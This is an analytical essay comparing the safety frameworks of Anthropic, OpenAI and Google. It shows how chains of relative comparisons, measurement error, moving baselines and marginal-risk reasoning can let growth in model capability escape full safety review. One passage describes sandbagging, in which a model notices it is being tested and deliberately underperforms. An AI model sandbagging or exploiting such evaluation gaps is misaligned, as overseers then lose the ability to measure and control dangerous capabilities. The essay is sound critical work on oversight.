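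Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the two executives would be reviewing a case staff had already made for a model's safety. The critic withdrew those parts of the complaint but still said the old policy had at least tied its response to a result, such as passing half of the tasks. Under the new policy, the decision depended on an internal process that the document mostly did not describe.

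Anthropic's answer to the question about flexibility is, in effect, that it had learned how poorly it could measure the buffer. That is a good reason not to claim a precise figure, but a weaker reason to have no figure at all, because a stated target lets people see when a company misses it. Anthropic reported the shortfall in one domain because its policy had included a numerical target.

The burden of proof affected the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them, because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests and the company could no longer rule out the need. A six-fold buffer is also meant to put safeguards in place before anyone has shown that the danger is real. For Opus 4, however, the company used its own judgement to decide when they were due, rather than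 a pass mark fixed in advance.

### Moving a warning level after a model reaches it

A warning level can be too low as well as too high. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a six-fold buffer is about six months of progress. A company without the necessary safeguards would have to stop that far short of the danger, and if the real gap were 20-fold, it would stop even earlier, unnecessarily. Frameworks therefore let developers revise their warning levels, but developers can do this when they have the most to gain from it.

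The 2023 policy let Anthropic replace a test that had proved too cautious if staff found that the test created a buffer of more than sixfold and confirmed that the model was not close to being dangerous. The board also had to approve the change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

The critic of the 2024 revision regarded even this as a serious loophole that allowed the company to "retroactively declare red lines green". The six-fold criterion and the board's approval make that harder, but the safety of the new level still depends on how accurately staff can estimate a capability that no model has yet shown. Suppose staff decide that a model becomes dangerous at 200 units when the true figure is 100. They move the warning level to one-sixth of 200, or about 33 units. A model just below that level can then quadruple to about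 133 units, well above the true danger point, before the next test.

Under Google's 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further development or deployment on hold or adopt additional measures, such as more precise early-warning tests. A better test could show that the first result was a false alarm, but it could also allow a project to continue while the company looked for a more favourable result.

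The April 2026 version of the framework calls these warning levels alert thresholds. They can be based on test results, expert assessments and other information. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. The original Anthropic protocol only outlined this useful provision. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous capability. If the risk is acceptable and the model remains "distant" from that capability, Google may update the threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate".

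The framework gives no number for "distant", whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a factor of six. Adjusting the warning level once, based on good evidence, does little harm and may correct a real mistake. Repeated adjustments are riskier, because a warning level limits total growth only if it stays fixed. A developer that raises it for each new model can pass any number of tests without ever having to stop.

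## How a chain of comparisons lets change escape review

The reference model can change over time, just as a warning level can. Suppose a developer must fully assess any model with at least four times the effective compute of its previous release. If each release has three times the effective compute of the one before, the developer never has to do a full assessment. After four such releases, its newest model has 81 times the effective compute of the last one that was fully assessed.

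A chain of comparisons lets change escape review when two conditions hold. First, the comparison decides whether a full assessment happens, so a model below the trigger gets a quick check at most. Second, the developer replaces the reference model with a newer one without fully assessing it, so each comparison starts from a model that nobody has examined closely. A developer can avoid the problem by fully assessing every model, even if it also compares each one with its predecessor. It can also always compare new models with the last one it fully assessed, so that small changes add up until they reach the trigger.

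Anthropic's 2025 policy required no further testing for a model below the trigger. That model did not become the reference for later comparisons, though, because the reference was always the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment.

A chain of comparisons can miss a large change in capability because small differences add up. If model B is not much more capable than model A, and model C is not much more capable than B, C may still be much more capable than A. A full assessment of A is therefore good evidence about B but weaker evidence about C. After enough steps, it is hardly evidence at all about the newest model, even if every comparison was accurate.

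### Four releases under four rules

In this example, a developer has fully assessed a model with 1 unit of effective compute. It then releases models with 3, 9, 27 and 81 units and publishes a short risk analysis with each. A four-fold increase over the reference model triggers a full assessment. For each of four rules for choosing the reference model, the table shows how far each release is ahead of the reference and whether the developer has to assess it fully.

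| Reference model | 3 units | 9 units | 27 units | 81 units | Limit on unreviewed change after n releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 3×, no | 3×, no | 3×, no | 3×, no | 4ⁿ |
| Last fully assessed model | 3×, no | 9×, yes | 3×, no | 9×, yes | 4 |
| Fixed original model | 3×, no | 9×, yes | 27×, yes | 81×, yes | 4, measured from the original |
| Any model with a published analysis | 3×, no | 3×, no | 3×, no | 3×, no | 4ⁿ if a short analysis counts, 4 if only a full assessment does |

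If a trigger of size T compares each model only with the previous release, capability can grow by a factor of just under Tⁿ over n releases without review. With a four-fold trigger, the limit is 256-fold after four releases and 1,024-fold after five. There is no upper limit on the total unreviewed change if the developer keeps releasing models.

If the reference is the last fully assessed model, any model that goes without a full assessment is less than T times ahead of one that had it, however many releases come between them. The model that sets off the trigger can be further ahead, because it adds a whole step to the accumulated gap. With three-fold steps, it could be almost 12 times ahead. The developer has to assess that model, but its testers may face a jump larger than T-fold. More growth can also occur before the assessment is finished. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for finishing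 it "ideally" within about a month of reaching the trigger, and at the company's estimate of 35-fold annual growth, a month adds about a third.

Comparing each model with a fixed original gives the same limit of T, but measured from a point that never moves. Once its models are four times ahead of the original, the developer has to fully assess every later model of that size or larger, including a bug fix with 82 units. The rule is safe because it eventually amounts to testing everything, so the comparison no longer helps the developer decide where to focus its testers' time.

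The effect of the last rule depends on what counts as an analysis. If only a full assessment counts, the rule is the same as comparing with the last fully assessed model. If a few paragraphs in a system card are enough, it is the same as comparing with the previous release. Fully assessing every third release would limit the gap, but the second release after each full assessment could still be almost 16 times ahead of the last fully assessed model. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy uses a rule of this kind to decide when to publish an analysis of a single model between Risk Reports, and a system card can count as an analysis under that rule.

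A rule also has to specify which earlier model counts as the reference, because a developer's releases do not always increase in capability. Many developers follow a large model with a small, cheap one. If the small model becomes the reference, the next large model looks like a huge advance and the developer has to assess it. The advance looks much smaller when compared with the most capable earlier model. That comparison is reasonable if the developer has fully assessed the earlier model, but otherwise it makes it easier for changes to escape review.

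### Frequent releases make the chain longer

A developer can unintentionally escape review under the previous-release rule by releasing models often. If effective compute grows by a factor of G in a year and the developer makes n evenly spaced releases, each step is G^(1/n). At 35-fold annual growth, a single release has 35 times the effective compute of its predecessor and two releases each have 5.9 times, so all of them set off a four-fold trigger. With three releases, each step is only 3.3-fold, and the developer never has to assess any of them. With ten, each step is about 1.4-fold, although the model at the end of the year is equally capable in every case.

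When developers wrote the first frameworks, large releases were rare. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for 352 days after the model's release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These models came from several developers, but the same pattern appears within a single company.

The table lists the OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, that scored higher on the index than any earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 is missing because it scored slightly below GPT-5. Where OpenAI released two models on the same day, the standard version comes first.

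| Model | Release date | Index score | Confidence interval | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 147.33–156.34 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 147.41–157.34 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 151.23–160.30 | 3.27 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 152.20–161.41 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 153.78–164.12 | 1.13 |
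| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.22 | 153.71–163.79 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 155.37–165.49 | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.63 | 156.38–165.91 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 158.43–170.30 | 2.66 |

OpenAI's best score rose by 11.3 points in eight and a half months, and no single step was larger than 3.3 points. If each release day is instead counted as one step, the largest was 4.2 points, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro. The total rise is almost half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which took 29 months to cover.

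Based on Ho and colleagues' estimates, each index point corresponds very roughly to a 1.28-fold increase in effective compute. The largest step in the table is therefore about 2.2-fold, and the whole series about 16-fold. With the lowest and highest values of k from the Llama models, the total could be between 10-fold and 50-fold, but the largest step stays below four-fold.

On the central estimate, a four-fold trigger corresponds to about 5.6 points. No model in the table is that far ahead of its predecessor. If GPT-5 is kept as the fixed reference, the last five models reach the trigger, starting with GPT-5.3 Codex. If the reference had moved to GPT-5.3 Codex after a full assessment, GPT-5.5 Pro would have been 5.4 points ahead, just short of the trigger.

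The series shows only that small steps add up. It does not show that OpenAI skipped a review of any of these models, and it does not include what the company tested. Epoch AI also revises past scores as new data come in, so OpenAI could not have seen these exact figures when it released each model.

### Separate tests that each fall short

A developer can also miss a large change by dividing it among several tests. Suppose a framework has one four-fold trigger for improvements in pre-training and another for improvements in post-training. A model that is three times better in each respect sets off neither trigger, but it is nine times better on tasks where both kinds of improvement help. In general, the unreviewed change can approach the product of all the triggers. Comparing every model with the last one fully assessed does not prevent this, because each improvement is still below its own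 trigger.

Whether this problem arises depends on how effective compute is defined. Anthropic's 2023 definition includes fine-tuning, so a developer that applied it as written would record a nine-fold increase and start a full assessment. The 2025 policy leaves post-training to the separate six-month limit, so a gain of just under four-fold and almost six months of new techniques can accumulate together without triggering a full assessment.

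The six-month limit may also allow gaps of more than six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the 2024 version of the policy for saying only that the company would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. The critic answered with an example in which staff check after five and a half months, find that the limit has not passed, and check again two months later, at seven and a half months. If post-training improves three-fold a year, it improves two-fold in that time, and combined with pre-training, the change could be almost eight-fold. Another commenter thought the company clearly intended to start its tests at six months. The critic agreed, but said that the text made it hard to tell exactly what Anthropic had promised.

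Separate tests for separate skills have a similar weakness. If a model completes each stage of a three-stage cyberattack half the time, it succeeds at the whole attack in one try out of eight. If a new model completes each stage 65% of the time, it succeeds in more than one try out of four. Each skill has improved by a factor of 1.3, but the chance of completing the attack has more than doubled. A developer that tests each stage separately and looks for a doubling would therefore see no reason for a review.

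How a framework combines its tests also matters. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment if either of its two conditions was met. Google's April 2026 framework requires a further assessment of a later version only if the model has materially improved and the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risks. If two tests each independently catch 80% of the changes that matter, a developer that acts on either one will catch 96% of them, while a developer that waits for both will catch 64%.

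### Measurement error, and "no significant difference"

If an estimate of effective compute can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, a model measured at 3.9 times its reference may be at almost six times. A developer that compares every model with the last one it fully assessed measures the total change each time, so unreviewed change stays below about six-fold. If it compares each model with the previous release instead, and its estimates are always too low by that factor, the errors multiply. After four releases, unreviewed change could approach 1,300-fold, compared with 256-fold if the estimates were accurate. Random errors would compound less because some of them cancel out.

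The errors probably lean in one direction. Testers may have had months to learn how to get the best out of the older model and only a few days with the new one. They will then underestimate how far the new model has advanced, and will do so again with every release. If they brought out the same share of what each model can do, such as half, the errors would cancel when the developer divides one result by the other.

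A developer may also make the same mistake in another way, by giving two models the same exam, finding no statistically significant difference, and concluding that they are equally capable. The result shows only that the exam was too short to tell them apart. On an exam with 200 questions, two models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 10 points before a standard test calls the difference significant. Four successive models could therefore score 50%, 57%, 64% and 71% without any neighbouring pair differing significantly, even though the 21-point difference between the first and last is far too large to attribute to chance.

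A shorter exam makes this worse. With 50 questions, the difference has to be about 20 points to be detected, so a developer that tests less carefully will find fewer reasons to test further. Comparing the models' answers question by question would detect smaller differences, though it would still miss some. The developer can conclude that a model is below the trigger only if the largest difference consistent with the results is below it.

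Each OpenAI model's confidence interval on the Epoch index overlaps with the next model's, but the interval for GPT-5 ends at 156.3 and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro begins at 158.4. Anyone who took overlapping intervals to mean "no change" would find no change at any of the eight steps, but a clear change from the first model to the last. Overlap is also a crude test, since two intervals can overlap even when the evidence for a difference is strong. Epoch AI instead counts any increase in the best estimate as a new lead, and warns that some of these increases are within the margin of error.

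### General scores that hide one skill

All four reference rules fail if the developer measures the wrong thing. A general score such as Epoch AI's index can hide a gain in one skill, and so can a simple average of 50 test scores. If a model's score on a virology test rises from 30% to 70%, that average goes up by only 0.8 points. If its scores on the other 49 tests each fall by one point, perhaps because the developer made the model smaller and cheaper, the average goes down. The model then looks slightly weaker in the comparison, even though it is much better at virology. A fixed reference doesn't help, because the new average may be no higher than the original model's.

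Anthropic's 2025 choice of risk-relevant tests reduces this dilution. But the company planned to combine results from areas such as coding and science in a weighted mix, so flat results in coding can still hide a large gain in biology. When Google decides whether a later version of a model has materially improved, it considers evidence including general benchmarks and the model's size and origin.

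Cybersecurity may be a recent example of rapid growth in one skill. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, over 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic announced that the model could find such vulnerabilities autonomously, and partner organisations were already using it to find and fix bugs.

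However, the number of disclosures is an indirect measure of the model's skill, because it also depends on how many people were looking for vulnerabilities and how much computing they used. Epoch AI's published table gives no index score for the early version of Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show whether the model's general capability rose just as sharply. The spike in disclosures is consistent with a jump in one skill, but it is weak evidence that a general score would have missed that jump.

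### Derived models and siblings

A developer often derives several models from one. It may fine-tune a model for a particular use, compress it to reduce costs, or sell a version that spends longer on each answer. It is usually sensible to treat these derived models as covered by the original assessment. But fine-tuning takes so little compute that a trigger based only on training compute would register almost no change, whatever the new version had learned. And if the developer compares each derived model only with its immediate parent, small differences can add up over several versions until the latest is very different from any model the testers assessed.

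Sibling models, released together as one family, can also differ more than their names suggest. On the Epoch index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5, a bigger step than the 2.4 points between GPT-5.4 and the next generation, GPT-5.5. The gap between standard and Pro also grew with each generation in the table, from 0.5 points for GPT-5 to 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7. The confidence intervals are several times wider than any of these gaps, so the trend is uncertain. Still, a developer that fully assesses only the standard version should not assume the results also hold for its sibling.

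Comparisons can also miss changes to a single model's settings. Epoch AI lists one index score per model, so GPT-5.5 has a score of 158.63 at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. If a developer raised the maximum amount of reasoning after release, a comparison based on such a score would show no change.

### Judges who get used to change

Some frameworks use a word such as "significant" or "material" instead of a number and let staff decide what qualifies. This can help, because a good judge will notice a jump in virology that doesn't show up in an average. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment even if a model had met neither of the two numerical conditions.

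People can miss a large change if they judge its size by the changes they have recently seen. Suppose a committee calls a release significant only if the step is at least twice as large as the previous one. Four releases advance by factors of 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75. Each step is only one and a half times as large as the last, so the committee never calls a release significant, although the final model is about 182 times ahead of the original. Even the previous-release rule, with its fixed four-fold trigger, would have caught the last two releases, because that trigger doesn't rise as progress speeds up.

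A committee could come to apply such a standard without noticing, even though none would write it down. A threefold advance that would have caused alarm in 2023 may look routine to staff who have already approved five of them. New staff don't remember the earlier models and may take the latest one as normal. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because finding that a model is significantly better can delay its release. Outsiders can at least ask for the measured ratio if the framework gives a number, but if it gives only a word such as "significantly", they have little basis for saying that the company applied it wrongly.

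### When the chain does no harm

A strong objection to this argument is that the choice of earlier model for comparison does not matter if the developer also tests every model against absolute thresholds. Suppose the quick check is a virology exam with a fixed warning level of 60%, and four successive models score 40%, 48%, 56% and 64%. None of them is much better than its predecessor, but the fourth passes the warning level and gets a full assessment. The first condition for escape no longer holds, because a model can reach a full assessment without setting off the relative trigger.

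Current frameworks partly support this objection. Google may run lightweight versions of its early-warning tests on later versions of a model to confirm that they remain below its thresholds. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must cover all the models the company has publicly deployed. A model that never counts as "significantly more capable" will therefore still appear in a Risk Report. The comparison mostly determines whether the public gets an analysis sooner.

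The strength of this objection depends on the quality of the regular tests. Google's lightweight tests are optional, and quick tests tend to repeat their mistakes. If a test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and its errors are independent, it will miss four dangerous models in a row less than 1% of the time. But if it misses them because it leaves out a skill or an elicitation technique, it will probably miss all four for the same reason. Once ordinary models easily pass a quick test, it can no longer show that a new model is safe. Staff may then argue instead that the new model is much like the old one, which starts the chain of comparisons again.

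Periodic reports also leave a gap. Anthropic can set the coverage date of a Risk Report up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after that. A model released the day after the coverage date could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. At 35-fold annual growth, effective compute increases about eight-fold in that time. This limit is twice the old four-fold trigger, but it does not grow with the number of releases.

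The objection is right about a developer that runs its full set of dangerous-capability tests on every model. Such a developer doesn't need a relative trigger, except perhaps to decide what to publish. But most developers have one because they want to avoid running the full set each time, and the more testing they skip, the more depends on their choice of reference model. The objection also relies on the absolute thresholds staying fixed, and some of them can move because they contain comparisons of their own.

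## Absolute thresholds and the baselines inside them

An absolute threshold starts with a scenario in which a model contributes to serious harm. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need for one of them. Staff then choose tests that should show whether a model has those capabilities. Someone has to weigh the results and decide, because no company can test a model by letting it take part in a real attack.

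OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet five conditions. The harm must be severe, there must be a plausible route to it, and staff must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way or at the same cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because its risks did not meet these conditions.

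### Current thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top universities. The team wants to develop a weapon that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Without advanced AI, it would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place.

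Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" such teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revision lowered the scale of harm required but raised the level of capability, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its scarcest expert. Anthropic's only stated reason was that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

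OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the company needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

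Google also has two levels, but they differ mainly in the scale of harm. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". The Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in April 2026, covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. At both levels, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

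Absolute thresholds depend heavily on how words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are interpreted. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for instance, requires a model to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether this means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also raises the concern that the cyber threshold depends on automation, because a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. Both complaints are fair. Even if a threshold's wording stays the same, a company can decide what it means after seeing the results.

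### Ruling a threshold out

For a long time, companies only had to show that their models were well below the thresholds. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Otherwise it had to add stronger safeguards first.

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, staff set a score in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold, and they send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. If the model stays below these scores, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It can also decide that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement.

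Easy tests are useful for ruling out a capability because a model that fails a basic biology exam is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and they give it an exam that 99% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%, and staff should run slower tests. But once 95% of harmless models can also pass the exam, a pass leaves the chance at about 10%.

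By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but staff did not know whether they had crossed it.

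To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. At 35-fold annual growth, effective compute rises about six-fold during a six-month trial. A trial that slow can provide evidence that the newest model is dangerous, since newer models are usually at least as capable as the one tested, but it provides little evidence that the newest model is safe.

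The threshold for automating AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In practice, Anthropic used a comparison with an earlier model to decide when to do some of the work that the absolute threshold was supposed to require.

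Google also accepts that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. For AI research, it can at least draw on its own staff's experience of how much its models help them, because it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. This approach would not work for weapons, because Google's employees are not trying to build them.

Tests are even less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is either to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume the model has the highest level of capability it might plausibly be hiding. The second option is safer, but it requires staff to make another estimate without direct evidence.

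### Safeguards without a verdict

Some companies have added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later judged that the safeguards were feasible and came at a reasonable cost.

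OpenAI first used its High level in the same way. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, and in February 2026 it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In both system cards, the company presented the decision as a precaution rather than a finding that the model had definitely reached the threshold.

These decisions protect the public even if the tests are inconclusive, but they are weak evidence for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it a strong case for governments and other companies to act. A company that acts because it is unsure has a much weaker case, and Anthropic listed this among the ways its policy had not worked as planned.

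Precaution is also easier when the safeguards are practical. Anthropic thought that its earlier policy's protections for the most capable future models might be impossible without help from others, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that can neither rule out having crossed a threshold nor build the required protection would have to stop. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, in February 2026 it separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

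OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it designated as Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it believed the model met the threshold. The company judged that a suitably equipped Astra could discover and exploit new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems on its own.

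The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it in August, after Astra had come close to the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had therefore described a capability that called for a response, but had left most of the response to be worked out when a model arrived.

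OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### The comparison inside the threshold

To say that a model "helps" someone build a weapon, a developer has to know what that person could have done without the model. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the think tank IAPS on Anthropic's first policy, proposed thresholds based on risk instead of capability, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Even this threshold needs a baseline, because "caused by AI" here means that the catastrophe would have been impossible without AI.

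The table shows what companies compare a model with in some of their current thresholds.

| Threshold | Baseline | Can the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | The company's own researchers in 2024 | No |
| Google, weapons and cyberattacks | A world without generative AI | Only through changes unrelated to generative AI |
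| Google, acceleration of AI research | "Historical rates" of progress | Yes, unless Google fixes the years |

The chain of comparisons can also occur inside a threshold that looks absolute. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of volunteers without AI produce a workable laboratory plan. With the help of four successive models, 15%, 28%, 40% and 52% do. If the threshold is a gain of 25 percentage points over people without AI, the third model reaches it with a gain of 35. But if the company compares each model with the one before, the gains are 10, 13, 12 and 12 points, and no model reaches the threshold.

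The baseline year also matters. Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes the help that models already gave that year, whereas OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. A new model must therefore be slightly more capable to meet Anthropic's definition, although neither baseline will rise as models improve.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. To reproduce the conditions of 2021, testers have to keep volunteers in the comparison group away from every AI tool, including the AI-written answers that search engines now display. Some of those volunteers will also have learned their biology with a chatbot's help, so they may do better than volunteers would have in 2021. That would make the new model's contribution look smaller than it is.

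Changes in the rest of the world also affect how dangerous a capability is. A vaccine that could be produced within weeks would make some biological attacks much less dangerous, whatever the models can do. A footnote to Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to move a model to a lower safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. Information that had become available through other companies' language models would not count. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that a catastrophic risk from rival models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

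### When rivals become the baseline

A company using marginal-risk reasoning asks how much its own model would add to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If an equally capable model is available with few restrictions, the company's model may add very little risk.

Google can use this reasoning when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. The threshold does not move, because Google measures it against a world without generative AI. But when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It may also recommend weaker protection for the model's weights if similar public models have weaker security. Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for deployment safeguards at its AI research and misalignment levels. That makes sense, because it would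 be no safer for Google's model to escape human control if a rival's model had already done so.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

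Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to acceptable absolute levels of risk whatever its rivals did. Anthropic then changed its position, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. An employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

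The new policy has some protections against misuse of this argument. Anthropic must still report the absolute risk that its models pose, even if their marginal contribution is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it by themselves.

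There is a good case for marginal-risk reasoning when a dangerous model is already free to download. A terrorist seeking help will use that model, so strict refusals by other models prevent few attacks and make legitimate work harder for biologists. The critic who found OpenAI's thresholds vague approved of its clause on competitors for a different reason. They thought a public promise to stay safer than rivals was better than none, even though they did not trust OpenAI to keep it. They also thought the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

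The objection to it is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each company's safeguards stop a determined attacker 90% of the time, independently of the others. With one model on the market, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting help. With five, the chance is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. The twentieth company adds only 1.4 percentage points, so it can truthfully say that its contribution is small. Other late entrants can say the same, even though together they have made the attacker far more likely to get help.

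Two companies can also use each other as an excuse for weak safeguards. If both have equally capable models with weak safeguards, neither could do much good by improving its safeguards alone, but they could if both improved. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival prevents some of this, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. If every developer followed that rule, safeguards might fall towards those of the least careful company, but no further. A developer that follows no such rule could still lower the standard for everyone.

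The comparison is also more convincing when the rival model's weights can be downloaded, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it or improve its safeguards, and a competing release that added little risk in March may then be the easiest source of dangerous help in June. Google's category of "publicly available models" does not distinguish between downloadable models and those a company runs itself.

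Competitors can also push a developer's standards up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it has promised to match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying its own development if necessary. It would also delay development if it had a significant lead and could not yet make such a case itself.

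A baseline can move even if it refers to people instead of other models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved and human capabilities grew. But if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI assistance, better models would raise the limit.

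OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the common measures. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy loss, so it shares the weaknesses of loss as a measure of capability.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rate of change, so its baseline is particularly important. The threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable" in the company's commitments on competitors. If a Risk Report covers such a model and its public version omits significant information, Anthropic must get an external review of the report.

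In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The baseline years were fixed, but readers noticed that the wording could mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or researchers who were twice as productive. Twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress, and computing power may also limit how fast researchers can go.

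In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in capabilities, and gave an example. If compute grows three-fold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows nine-fold. Two years at that rate give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in one year. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 years' progress at the old rate. In general, if the normal growth factor is *g*, the doubled rate gives *g*². With the 35-fold growth that Anthropic had earlier estimated for 2018 to 2024, that would be 1,225-fold.

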